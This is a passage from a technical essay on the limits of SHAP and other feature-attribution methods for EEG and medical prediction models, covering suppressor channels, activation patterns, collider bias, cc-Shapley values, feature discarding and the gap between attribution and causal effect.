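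The guarantee concerns the worst case, so SHAP values for a particular EEG network may still be more informative than guesses, and most attribution methods are accurate for linear models. The paper also reports failures on average, both for random polynomials and on eight standard data sets. It recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, to find out how a detector responds to alpha power, a researcher can raise alpha power by 10% in each held-out epoch and record the change in output.

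*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem relies on complicated functions, and shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features include a correlated group. It also proves that attributions to groups can succeed in such cases, which is another reason to treat neighbouring electrodes as one player. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions the axioms and instead builds attributions up from simple functions. One of its proofs shows why attributions that have to add up need a baseline. A model that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so every attribution should be zero, but without a baseline the attributions would have to add up to 5.

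A minimal rule is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees a model's prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva object to SHAP because it can favour features that appear in no such rule. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a feature that does appear in one can have a Shapley value of zero. This can happen in a model with only two on/off features, if all four combinations are equally common in the background data.

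| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 |
| On | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 2 |
| Off | Off | −2 |

When A and B are both on, A alone fixes the output at 1. But the average output is 0.5 with neither known, 1 with only A known and 1.5 with only B known. Adding A first raises the average by 0.5 and adding it second lowers it by 0.5, so A's SHAP value is 0. B's is 0.5.

These numbers would badly mislead someone who wants to know which features guarantee the output. They are still correct for the question SHAP addresses, because A's two effects cancel. The dispute is therefore mainly about what "important" should mean. It is also unclear how often the dispute matters in practice, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves open how common such functions are.

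*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole approach fundamentally flawed and suggested that some coalitions should not count. Two later papers in the same line of research, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025), keep the Shapley formula and attribute the problem to the value function. One alternative value function gives a coalition a value of 1 if its features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives A all the credit and B none. Applying this rule to a neural network would require determining whether any values of the missing features could change the prediction, which is rarely practical for a model with thousands of EEG readings as input.

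## Why an important feature may be unrelated to the outcome

A feature can have a stable rank and a faithful attribution but no association with the outcome. This happens when a model uses the feature, which statisticians call a suppressor, to remove noise from another feature.

### A channel that records only noise

Suppose a model has to tell two equally common mental states apart, $z = 1$ and $z = -1$. Channel 1 records the brain signal $z$ plus some noise $\eta$, and channel 2 records only the noise:

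$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta.$$

The noise is independent of the mental state and follows a standard normal distribution. A model that uses only channel 2 therefore does no better than chance, while one that uses only channel 1 is right 84% of the time. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ cancels the noise and outputs exactly $z$, so it is always right.

In an epoch with $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1$, the channels read 0 and −1, and the output is 1. Both channels average zero, so interventional SHAP gives each channel its weight times its reading. Channel 1 gets $1 \times 0 = 0$, and channel 2, which contains no brain signal, gets $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, the full output.

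Conditional SHAP uses the expected output given each channel alone. A reading of 0 on channel 1 is equally likely to come from a signal of 1 with noise of −1 or a signal of −1 with noise of 1, so the expected output is 0. It is also 0 given channel 2, which carries no information about $z$. The expected output rises to 1 only when both channels are known, so each channel gets a SHAP value of 0.5.

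Other epochs with $z = 1$ give different values. Each pair lists channel 1 first.

| Noise | Readings | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (0.98, 0.02) |

Over many epochs, the mean absolute interventional SHAP values are 1.17 for channel 1 and 0.80 for channel 2, and the conditional values are 0.78 and 0.22. Channel 1 ranks first under both methods, but a signal channel does not always rank first. If a third channel also records $z + \eta$, a model can average the two signal channels and subtract channel 2, the noise channel. Each signal channel then has an interventional importance of only 0.58, and the noise channel ranks first with 0.80.

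### Shared noise in EEG and other signals

EEG electrodes often pick up the same noise. A blink produces a large voltage at Fp1, on the forehead, and a smaller one at F3 behind it. If F3 carries a useful brain signal, a model can predict better by subtracting a fraction of Fp1, even if blinking has nothing to do with the outcome. Noise at the reference electrode enters every channel, so any channel with little brain signal can help remove it. *Decoding Vigilance with NIRS*, which predicted reaction times from light-based measurements of blood oxygen in the brain, warns that its channels with correlated noise can get strong weights because they "clean" other channels.

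Suppressors also occur among computed features. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease from blood pressure more accurately if age is also an input. Age may then get a large attribution even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

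Suppression may also explain why F7 and F8 ranked first in the motor imagery study. The network may have used these electrodes to remove eye activity from the channels over the motor areas. Training a model on the suspected features alone can test this, because a pure suppressor can't predict the outcome by itself. In Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues' retraining experiment, a model trained on only the ten suspected electrodes predicted better than chance, so as a group they did more than remove noise from other channels.

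### Model weights and activation patterns

Before SHAP was introduced, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a linear model can give a large weight to a channel that is statistically independent of the brain process under study. They distinguish forward models, which describe how brain activity produces the recorded signals, from backward models, such as classifiers, which work from the signals back to the brain activity. A backward model's weights show how to extract a signal, including how to cancel noise. They do not show where the signal is, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding which brain tissue to remove.

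For linear models, they proposed converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. With one output, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(f)},$$

where $w$ contains the weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the example, channel 1 has a variance of 2 (1 from the signal and 1 from the noise), channel 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output has a variance of 1, so

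$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 - 1 \\ 1 - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights have the same size in both channels, but the pattern is nonzero only in channel 1, the only channel that contains the signal. Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between a channel and the model's output, divided by the output's variance, so a channel that is uncorrelated with the output has an entry of zero, whatever its weight.

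Researchers who decode brain signals now use these patterns routinely. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applied the formula to find which cortical areas contributed to a speech decoder. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* plotted patterns instead of weights to check whether the signals its classifiers extracted came from the motor areas.

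However, an activation pattern does not show which channels the model uses. In the earlier example of two electrodes with a correlation of 0.8, the model uses only the first, so its weights are $(1, 0)$. The pattern is $(1, 0.8)$ because the second electrode also contains most of the signal. Patterns help locate a signal, but finding the inputs a model depends on requires the weights or interventional SHAP.

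The formula also applies only to linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea by fitting a linear model around one prediction, as LIME does, and using nearby data to convert its weights into a pattern. This removes suppressors specific to that neighbourhood, but the result depends on how well the linear model fits there.

### Other methods and other value functions

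Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of explanation methods do with a suppressor. They used a general version of the two-channel example, in which the strength and correlation of the noise can vary. For the version here, several of the methods give these values:

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
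|---|---|---|
| Model weight, or gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error when the weight is set to zero | 2 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error when the channel is shuffled | 4 | 2 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

LIME, Integrated Gradients and partial dependence plots, which show the average output at each value of a feature, also give the noise channel some importance. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse a decision. The second and third rows show a problem with relying on deletion tests. Removing channel 2 makes the model worse, so a deletion test will confirm that a high attribution for it is faithful.

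Shapley values depend on the value function. Wilming and colleagues found that both interventional and conditional SHAP credit the noise channel. They also tried a value function based on $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. If we retrain the model for each coalition, $R^2$ is 0.5 with channel 1 alone, 0 with channel 2 (the noise channel) alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are then 0.75 for channel 1 and 0.25 for the noise channel.

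One version of the payoff gives the noise channel a Shapley value of zero. It keeps the full model and splits its $R^2$ into one term per feature, the feature's standardised weight times its correlation with the outcome. Channel 2, the noise channel, is uncorrelated with the outcome, so its term is zero in every coalition. But this payoff credits channel 1 alone with an $R^2$ of 1, which no linear model could achieve using only that channel. The zero results from building the correlation with the outcome into the payoff, so it is little evidence about Shapley values in general. Martin and Haufe (2026) caution in *cc-Shapley* that the result holds only for this example and this approximation.

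Haufe, Wilming and colleagues define a requirement called the statistical association property. A method meets it if it gives non-zero importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. In the two-channel example, activation patterns meet this requirement but SHAP does not.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe trace suppression to collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence, and those two become associated once we hold it fixed. Channel 1 is a collider because both the brain signal and the noise affect it. The signal and the noise are independent, but if we know that channel 1 reads 0 and the noise is −1, we can infer that the signal is 1.

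Their main example is a blood test for diabetes before which the patient ate breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading $G$ depends on the carbohydrates eaten $C$, on whether the patient has diabetes ($Y = 1$) or not ($Y = 0$), and on random variation $U$:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast contains 60 units of carbohydrate on average, and the amount has no effect on who has the disease. A patient with a glucose reading of 140 after an average breakfast has a 93% probability of diabetes. If the breakfast contained 100 units, the probability at the same reading is only about 2%, because the food explains the high glucose.

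The second patient's Shapley value for carbohydrates is −0.30. In a beeswarm plot, large breakfasts would fall left of zero, and a reader could easily conclude that eating more carbohydrates protects against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe's remedy is the causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley value. It keeps the usual Shapley weights but changes how the other features enter. The contribution of feature $X_j$ to a coalition $S$ becomes

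$$E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)].$$

Here $do(S)$ means setting the features in $S$ from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. This changes the patient, whereas interventional SHAP changes only the numbers entered into a program. If a doctor fixed a patient's glucose at 140 with an infusion, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Learning what the patient ate would not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero.

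| | Shapley value | cc-Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Carbohydrates | −0.30 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.13 | 0.17 |

In the last row, the ordinary Shapley values add up to −0.13, because this patient's probability of diabetes is 13 percentage points below the average. The cc-Shapley values add up to +0.17, as if the patient's risk were above average. The cc-Shapley values therefore show which features are related to the disease, but they do not explain this patient's prediction.

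Collider bias can also reverse the apparent effect of a real cause. In a second simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes, and the other features were blood glucose and average blood sugar, both of which diabetes affects. Ordinary Shapley values gave a high BMI a negative contribution, while cc-Shapley values gave it a positive one. Martin and Haufe prove more generally that a feature gets a cc-Shapley value of zero if the causal graph contains no open path between it and the outcome. (A path through a collider is closed until we hold the collider, or something it affects, fixed.)

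The method requires that causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which. Martin and Haufe also assume that no hidden variable affects several of the others. EEG data almost always break this assumption because neighbouring electrodes pick up the same unrecorded sources, so a researcher would have to include those sources in the graph. The calculation also needs two fitted models for every combination of feature and coalition, which is too many for a table of 80 band powers. For now, cc-Shapley values are most useful for a few features whose causes researchers understand well, such as age, medication and heart rate.

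### The model does use the noise channel

The credit SHAP gives channel 2 is correct as a description of the model, and is a mistake only if we read it as a statement about the brain. The model computes $x_1 - x_2$, so if the second electrode came loose and recorded a flat line, accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%. An engineer needs to know this and couldn't learn it from an explanation that gave channel 2 zero importance.

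Haufe, Wilming and colleagues reply that the meaning of "using a feature" is unclear in such cases. If the person blinks harder, the noise increases in both channels but the output stays the same. The model's output is statistically independent of channel 2, even though the formula contains it. They add that most users want to know more than which features the formula contains. A neurologist who checks whether the top-ranked channels make medical sense might reject a perfect model because it relies on an electrode next to the eye.

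Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that such disputes mix up different questions, each with its own meaning of "irrelevant". For channel 2, the answers are:

| Question | Channel 2 |
|---|---|
| Does the model's output change if only this input changes? | Yes |
| Is the feature associated with the outcome on its own? | No |
| Does it add information once the other features are known? | Yes |
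| Does the best achievable error rise without it? | Yes |
| Would changing it in the body change the outcome? | No |

This seems the right way to settle the matter. Interventional SHAP addresses the first question, and readers make a mistake when they treat its results as answers to the second or fifth. Authors can make that mistake less likely by reporting each top feature's own association with the outcome, measured across people, next to its SHAP value. Readers can then see that a feature with a high SHAP value but no association may be a suppressor.

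### Features that matter only together

Ranking features by their own association with the outcome, instead of by SHAP, would remove suppressors, but it would also remove features that are informative only in combination with others.

Suppose each of two electrodes shows either a peak (1) or a trough (−1) at a given moment, independently and with equal probability. The outcome is 1 if they match and −1 if they differ, so $y = x_1x_2$. Neither electrode is associated with the outcome on its own, but together they determine it. The activation pattern for a model that computes $x_1x_2$ is $(0, 0)$, which would suggest that neither electrode matters. When both electrodes show a peak, SHAP gives each 0.5. Raskutti and colleagues use the same example with features coded as 0 and 1. This case is a concern in EEG research because measures of synchrony depend on how two channels relate to each other.

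The SHAP values here are 0.5 and 0.5, and both electrodes are equally important. The conditional values were the same for the noisy epoch at the start of this section, where the second channel contained only noise. The attributions therefore don't distinguish the two cases.

Even complete data may not show whether a feature helps determine the outcome. Suppose instead that the brain state $y$ determines the true signal at electrode 1, but a faulty amplifier randomly flips its sign, and channel 2 records whether a flip occurred. Then $x_1 = y\,x_2$. Because all the values are 1 or −1, this produces the same combinations, with the same frequencies, as $y = x_1x_2$. Channel 2 helps determine the outcome in the first case, but in the second it is a suppressor that only records a fault. No method that uses only the data can distinguish the two cases, which is the best argument for requiring a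 causal graph, as Martin and Haufe do. When both channels read 1, their method gives channel 2 a value of 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second.

### Dropping features with low SHAP values

Researchers often use SHAP rankings to decide which features or electrodes to drop. A SHAP value of zero in one epoch does not justify dropping a feature or electrode. In the first row of the suppressor example, channel 1 had an interventional SHAP value of zero even though it was the only channel that contained brain signal.

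A feature can have a SHAP value of zero in every epoch and still affect the model's output. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a two-feature model whose output clearly depends on the first feature, although that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero for every case in the data. This is possible because the model's outputs for spliced inputs, which never occur in the data, can cancel the feature's effect on real cases.

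As a smaller example of the cancellation, suppose two neighbouring electrodes are always both quiet (0) or both active (1), and each state is equally common.

| Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Occurs in the data | Output | SHAP value of electrode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0.5 |

Electrode 1 has a global importance of zero, but if it came loose and read 0 while electrode 2 was active, the output would rise from 1 to 2.

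Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that both the explained cases and the background include the missing combinations. In this example, electrode 1's importance rises from 0 to 0.25. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of feature values, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations.

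Bhattacharjee and colleagues' guarantee for small values is much weaker. Suppose a model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value after shuffling is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the model below $d^2\varepsilon$ on shuffled data. With 80 band powers and an importance of 0.001, this limit is 6.4, which is useless because the squared difference between two outputs in that range cannot exceed 1. With five regions as features and the same importance, the limit is 0.025. The guarantee also applies only to shuffled data, which may look quite unlike real EEG. The researchers say that better methods exist for selecting features, and they offer theirs to people who already use SHAP for this.

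A feature can have a high Shapley value without being needed. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, studied Shapley values with predictive performance as the payoff. In one example, an outcome $T$ is the sum of three independent features, A, B and C, plus noise. A fourth feature, S, is the same sum with different noise, like an electrode that picks up three sources at once.

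| Feature | Shapley value | $R^2$ of the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.255 | 0.750 |
| A, B or C | 0.165 each | 0.625 |

All four features together have an $R^2$ of 0.750, so dropping the top-ranked feature, S, does not lower it, while dropping any of the others makes predictions worse. S ranks first because it is the best single predictor, and Shapley values average a feature's contribution over small coalitions as well as large ones. In a second example, a redundant feature had a Shapley value of 0.219, more than the combined value of the two features that made it redundant (0.181).

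These results don't apply directly to every kind of SHAP. The best linear model in the first example gives S a weight of zero, so the interventional SHAP value of S would be zero. Conditional SHAP would give S a nonzero value, as would any method that refits the model for each coalition. Ma and Tourani describe their theorems as possibility results and leave open how often such cases occur in real data.

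To test whether a feature is necessary, researchers should retrain the model without it and compare performance on held-out people. As with deletion tests, they should also remove neighbouring electrodes together, because removing O1 and O2 separately could make both seem unnecessary.

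## Why importance is not a causal effect

Retraining a model without a feature shows whether the model needs that feature to predict well, but a doctor usually wants to know whether changing the feature would help the patient.

### Changing an input or changing a person

Suppose a model estimates the probability of an anxiety disorder partly from beta power at C3. A programmer could type a smaller number into the feature table, which would change the model's output and nothing else. A technician could let gel spread from C3 to the reference electrode, which would shrink the recorded voltage without affecting the brain. A doctor could give a drug that reduces beta activity in the cortex. Of these three changes, only the drug could affect the disorder, and it might not.

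Interventional SHAP describes the programmer's change, because the $do$ in its value function, $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, only sets the program's inputs. A claim about treatment concerns

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)],$$

where $Y$ is the disorder and $do$ means changing the activity in the person's brain. A trained model and some background data are enough for interventional SHAP but not for the effect of a treatment, which depends on how the brain activity and the disorder affect each other.

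### Benzodiazepines and beta power

Doctors prescribe benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam and midazolam, mostly for anxiety and mood disorders. These drugs also raise beta power. In *Mechanisms underlying the EEG biomarker in Dup15q syndrome*, healthy adults took 5 mg of midazolam, and an hour later their EEG power near 23 Hz had risen by about 30% at three midline electrodes. They had no disorder that could explain the rise, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out an effect of time alone.

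A placebo comparison deals with that problem. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of single and multiple doses of zuranolone* tested a drug that acts on the same type of receptor but is not a benzodiazepine. Low-beta power was higher after a 30 mg dose than after placebo at five, six and eight hours, while a 10 mg dose made no clear difference. Each group had only five to eight people.

Szponar, Dzianok and colleagues (2026), in *Brainwaves under medication*, looked for the same effect in 24,366 recordings from two psychiatric hospitals in Warsaw. They matched patients who took benzodiazepines with patients on other drugs by age, sex, diagnosis and hospital, and repeated the matching ten times. Beta power was higher in the benzodiazepine group than in patients on other drugs or matched patients who took no psychiatric drugs. The matching did not cover symptom severity, so this study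 alone could not establish that benzodiazepines caused the difference, but together with the results from healthy people, it is strong evidence that they did.

In the simplest version of the example, the disorder affects beta power only through the prescription:

$$\text{anxiety disorder} \rightarrow \text{benzodiazepine} \rightarrow \text{beta power}.$$

Suppose a study has equal numbers of patients and controls, and beta power is high in 90% of people who take the drug and 20% of those who don't.

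| | Take a benzodiazepine | Have high beta power |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 80% | 76% |
| Controls | 5% | 23.5% |

A model whose only input is beta power should output 0.76 for people with high beta power and 0.24 for everyone else. The average output is 0.50, so high beta power has a SHAP value of +0.26. Changing that input from high to low would lower the output from 0.76 to 0.24. Stopping the drug would also lower beta power in most patients who take it, but they would still have the disorder and would have lost their treatment.

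The relation can even reverse among treated patients. Szponar and colleagues cite evidence that a larger rise in beta power after a benzodiazepine goes with a larger fall in anxiety. The model would then give its highest scores to some of the people the drug helped most.

If the researchers add medication to the inputs, beta power adds no predictive information in this example. The best model outputs 0.94 for people who take the drug and 0.17 for those who don't, whatever their beta power, so beta power gets an interventional SHAP value of zero. But this model would be useless for screening, because it relies on a prescription that a doctor wrote after diagnosing the disorder.

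*Associations between psychotropic drugs and rsEEG connectivity and network characteristics* calls medication a confounder, as researchers often do. In this graph it is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another, because it does not cause the diagnosis. Either way, someone looking for an EEG sign of the disorder itself should compare people on the same medication. The EEG alone may not distinguish the effects of a drug from those of the disorder. In people with Dup15q syndrome, a genetic condition caused by extra copies of part of chromosome 15, beta power peaks at 23.1 Hz even without midazolam, almost exactly where the drug produced its peak.

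### Confounding, reverse causation, mediation and selection

Four patterns explain most of the gaps between importance and causal effect.

| Pattern | Causal graph |
|---|---|
| Confounding | heart rate ← smoking → lung cancer |
| Reverse causation | infection → heart rate |
| Mediation | blood loss → blood pressure → fainting |
| Selection | irregular heartbeat → in the study ← insomnia |

Smoking raises the resting heart rate and causes lung cancer, so a model may use heart rate to predict cancer. A drug that slows the heart would not prevent the cancer. Age can play the same role as smoking. In the CAP sleep data, age was related to both the diagnoses and heart-rate variability.

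An infection can raise the heart rate, so a model that uses smartwatch data could detect infections quite well. Slowing the heart would make the model miss the infection without curing it. The benzodiazepine example also involves reverse causation, with the prescription as a mediator.

Mediation can make a real cause look unimportant. If blood loss leads to fainting only by lowering blood pressure, a model that receives both measurements can predict fainting from blood pressure alone. Blood loss can then have an interventional SHAP value of zero, although stopping the bleeding would prevent the faint.

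The way people are selected for a dataset can create associations that do not exist in the wider population. Suppose 10% of people have an irregular heartbeat, 10% have insomnia, and the two are unrelated. A sleep laboratory admits anyone with at least one of the two. Only 10% of its patients with insomnia have an irregular heartbeat, but all of its patients without insomnia do, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained on these patients would treat a regular heartbeat as a sign of insomnia. Admission is a collider here, like the glucose reading in the breakfast example.

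### A simulation with known effects

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against reading SHAP plots as causal. They simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, trained boosted trees on eight features, and compared the SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

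| Feature | As the feature rises, SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Rise | None |
| Advertising spending | Rise | None |
| Discount | Fall | Small increase |
| Sales calls | Rise too little | Increase |
| State of the economy | Rise | Increase |

Customers who need the product use it more and are more likely both to report bugs and to renew. Need is not an input to the model, so bug reports serve as a proxy for it and predict renewal, even though encountering a bug makes renewal slightly less likely. Hospital data can have the same problem. The number of ECGs a patient has had may predict heart disease, because doctors order more ECGs for people they are worried about.

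Discounts go mainly to customers with little need for the product, which explains why the model associates larger discounts with fewer renewals. Advertising is different because the company has measured everything that affects how much it spends. It spends more on customers who use the product often or have recently upgraded, and both raise renewals. The boosted trees could have used those two features directly, but training favours simple models, so they used advertising spending, which summarises both in one number.

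Sales calls do increase renewals, partly by leading to other contact with the company. The model also receives the number of contacts, so SHAP attributes part of the calls' effect to that feature. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the SHAP values came closer to the true effect. Only the economy's relation to renewal is undistorted, because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else.

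### Double machine learning

Dillon and colleagues then estimated the effect of advertising with double machine learning, a method for removing the influence of measured confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest, $T$, from the confounders, $W$.
2. Train another model to predict the outcome, $Y$, from the same confounders.
3. Subtract both predictions and test whether the remainders are related.

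The estimated effect of one extra unit of the feature is the slope

$$\theta = \frac{E[\tilde T\,\tilde Y]}{E[\tilde T^2]}, \qquad \tilde T = T - E[T \mid W], \quad \tilde Y = Y - E[Y \mid W].$$

For example, let age $W$, heart-rate variability $T$ and a risk score $Y$ all have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose $T = -0.6W + u$ and $Y = 0.5W + v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unrelated noise. A simple regression of risk on heart-rate variability has a slope of −0.30, as if higher variability lowered risk. Subtracting the part that age predicts from both variables leaves only $u$ and $v$, which are unrelated, so the slope becomes zero.

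For advertising, the method correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). But it wrongly estimated a large negative effect for discounts, even after controlling for every other measured feature, because the customer's need was not measured and so could not be controlled for. In an EEG study, unrecorded medication could cause the same kind of error.

Choosing control variables also requires causal knowledge. Controlling for a mediator removes the part of an effect that passes through it. Dillon and colleagues advise controlling for a feature when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder can create a false effect, while controlling unnecessarily tends to hide or split a real one. That advice does not work for colliders. In the breakfast example, accounting for glucose made carbohydrates seem to protect against diabetes.

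### When attributions and causal effects agree

Dillon and colleagues' economy feature worked because it was independent of the other inputs and of anything unmeasured that affects renewal. More generally, interventional SHAP values can describe a causal effect under these conditions:

- The feature affects the outcome, and the outcome does not affect the feature.
- No unmeasured variable affects both of them.
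- The model includes any measured confounders, and the feature varies enough on its own for the model to separate its effect from theirs.
- The model does not include mediators, if the question is about the feature's total effect, or colliders.
- Selection into the study has not created the association.
- The model has learned the relation accurately.

Even then, the causal effect corresponds to a difference between two SHAP values, because a single value depends on the background. In a linear model with a weight of 0.02 on alpha power, raising alpha power from 20 to 30 increases its SHAP value by 0.20 for any background. If all the conditions hold, the outcome should also rise by 0.20 on average.

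Few measurements of the body meet these conditions. A randomly assigned drug dose or stimulus comes much closer, because randomisation makes it independent of age, illness and everything else that preceded the assignment.

### Rules for models of brain signals

In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) worked out which causal conclusions different models of brain data allow. An encoding model predicts a brain feature from the experimental condition. A decoding model predicts the condition from brain features, as do most models that researchers explain with SHAP.

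The causal interpretation also depends on the order of events. In a stimulus-based experiment, researchers present a randomly chosen sound or instruction and then record brain activity. In a response-based experiment, they record brain activity before observing what the person does.

The rules combine two tests. A feature is relevant for encoding if, considered alone, it varies with the condition. It is relevant for decoding if it still helps predict the condition once all other features are known.

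| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | After a random stimulus | Before a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Possibly a cause of the response |
| Yes | No | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

In both kinds of experiment, relevance for decoding does not by itself establish whether a feature has a causal role. A relevant feature may be only a suppressor, and a real effect may be irrelevant. For example, if a sound changes activity in one brain area and that area then changes activity in a second, the second area adds nothing to decoding the sound once the first is known.

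Encoding models allow a clear conclusion about effects only when the stimulus is random. Alpha power just before a word appears may predict whether someone later remembers the word. Alpha power could affect memory, or a hidden variable such as alertness could affect both. An encoding model can still rule out causes, because a feature that does not vary with the response is not a cause of it.

Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG from 18 men who followed on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They used an encoding model to identify the rhythms that the instruction affected, and a decoding model to help separate direct from indirect effects. The directly affected rhythms included those over the sensorimotor cortex, the back of the head, or both. The instruction affected rhythms in areas such as the precuneus only indirectly, through activity elsewhere.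 "Direct" here means that no other measured feature lies between the instruction and the rhythm, so recording more of the brain could change which effects count as direct.

The rules depend on faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects never cancel so exactly that they leave no association. The two electrodes in the previous section that mattered only as a pair violate this assumption, so someone applying the rules would wrongly conclude that neither is a cause. The rules can also give wrong answers with real data, because a study of 20 people may fail to detect an association that exists.

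A SHAP ranking is only a rough guide to relevance for decoding, because it describes one trained model and averages over coalitions of every size. For a linear model, the activation patterns described earlier can show relevance for encoding if the data are normally distributed. But a diagnosis fits neither kind of experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign a disease and usually record the EEG after it begins. Even a clear difference in beta power between patients and controls could therefore be due to age or another confounder.

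### Shapley values that use a causal graph

Several methods are designed to build causal knowledge into the Shapley calculation. They differ in their assumptions and in whether they explain the model or the outcome.

| Method | How it uses causal knowledge | What the analyst must supply | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Averages only over orders that respect the causal order | A partial causal order | The model's output |
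| Causal Shapley values | $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, with effects on other features | A causal order of groups of features, with confounded groups marked | The model's output |
| do-Shapley values | $v(S) = E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | A full causal graph | The outcome, or the model's output in place of $Y$ |

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives up the symmetry property, because treating a cause and its effect alike can hide which is which. Each order $\pi$ in which features can join gets a weight $w(\pi)$:

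$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

where $P_i^\pi$ contains the features that come before $i$. The weights add up to 1, and equal weights give ordinary Shapley values. An analyst who wants to emphasise root causes gives weight only to orders in which causes come before their effects. Partial knowledge is enough. As *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, someone who knows only that age comes before everything else can put age first and leave the remaining features in random order.

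Causal Shapley values keep the symmetry property but change the value function. Setting a feature also changes the features it affects, but not its own causes. If a model uses age and heart-rate variability, setting age to 70 lowers the expected variability, but setting variability to a low value does not change the expected age. According to the documentation for the software package *shapr* (2025), the user must arrange the features into causally ordered groups and mark each group as confounded or not. Without that marking, the method could not distinguish features in a group that affect each other from those that merely share a hidden cause.

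*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain to show how the results differ. A cause $X$ affects a mediator $M$, which affects an outcome $Y$. We can think of $X$ as a drug dose, $M$ as its level in the blood and $Y$ as drowsiness. $M$ equals $X$ plus noise, $Y$ equals $M$ plus noise, and all three average 0.5. The best prediction of $Y$ is $M$, so for a person with $X = M = 1$, the prediction is 0.5 above average.

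| Method | Dose | Blood level |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | 0.50 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 0.50 | 0 |
| Causal and do-Shapley | 0.25 | 0.25 |

None of these rows lists the causal effects. Raising the dose from 0.5 to 1 increases expected drowsiness by 0.50, and so does raising the blood level directly by the same amount. Those effects add up to 1.00, but the Shapley values must sum to 0.50. A do-Shapley value is therefore a share of a combined effect and can be smaller than the effect of changing the feature.

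### Predicting a cause from its effects

Models that diagnose a disease from EEG often predict a cause from its effects, and causal variants of SHAP can mislead in such cases. Urbaniak and colleagues also used their chain to predict $X$ from $M$ and $Y$. Neither affects $X$, so they argue that both should get zero credit. Conditional SHAP gave $M$ 0.219 and $Y$ 0.139. Causal Shapley values, which the paper calls Causal SHAP, lowered the credit for $Y$ to zero but raised it for $M$ to 0.357.

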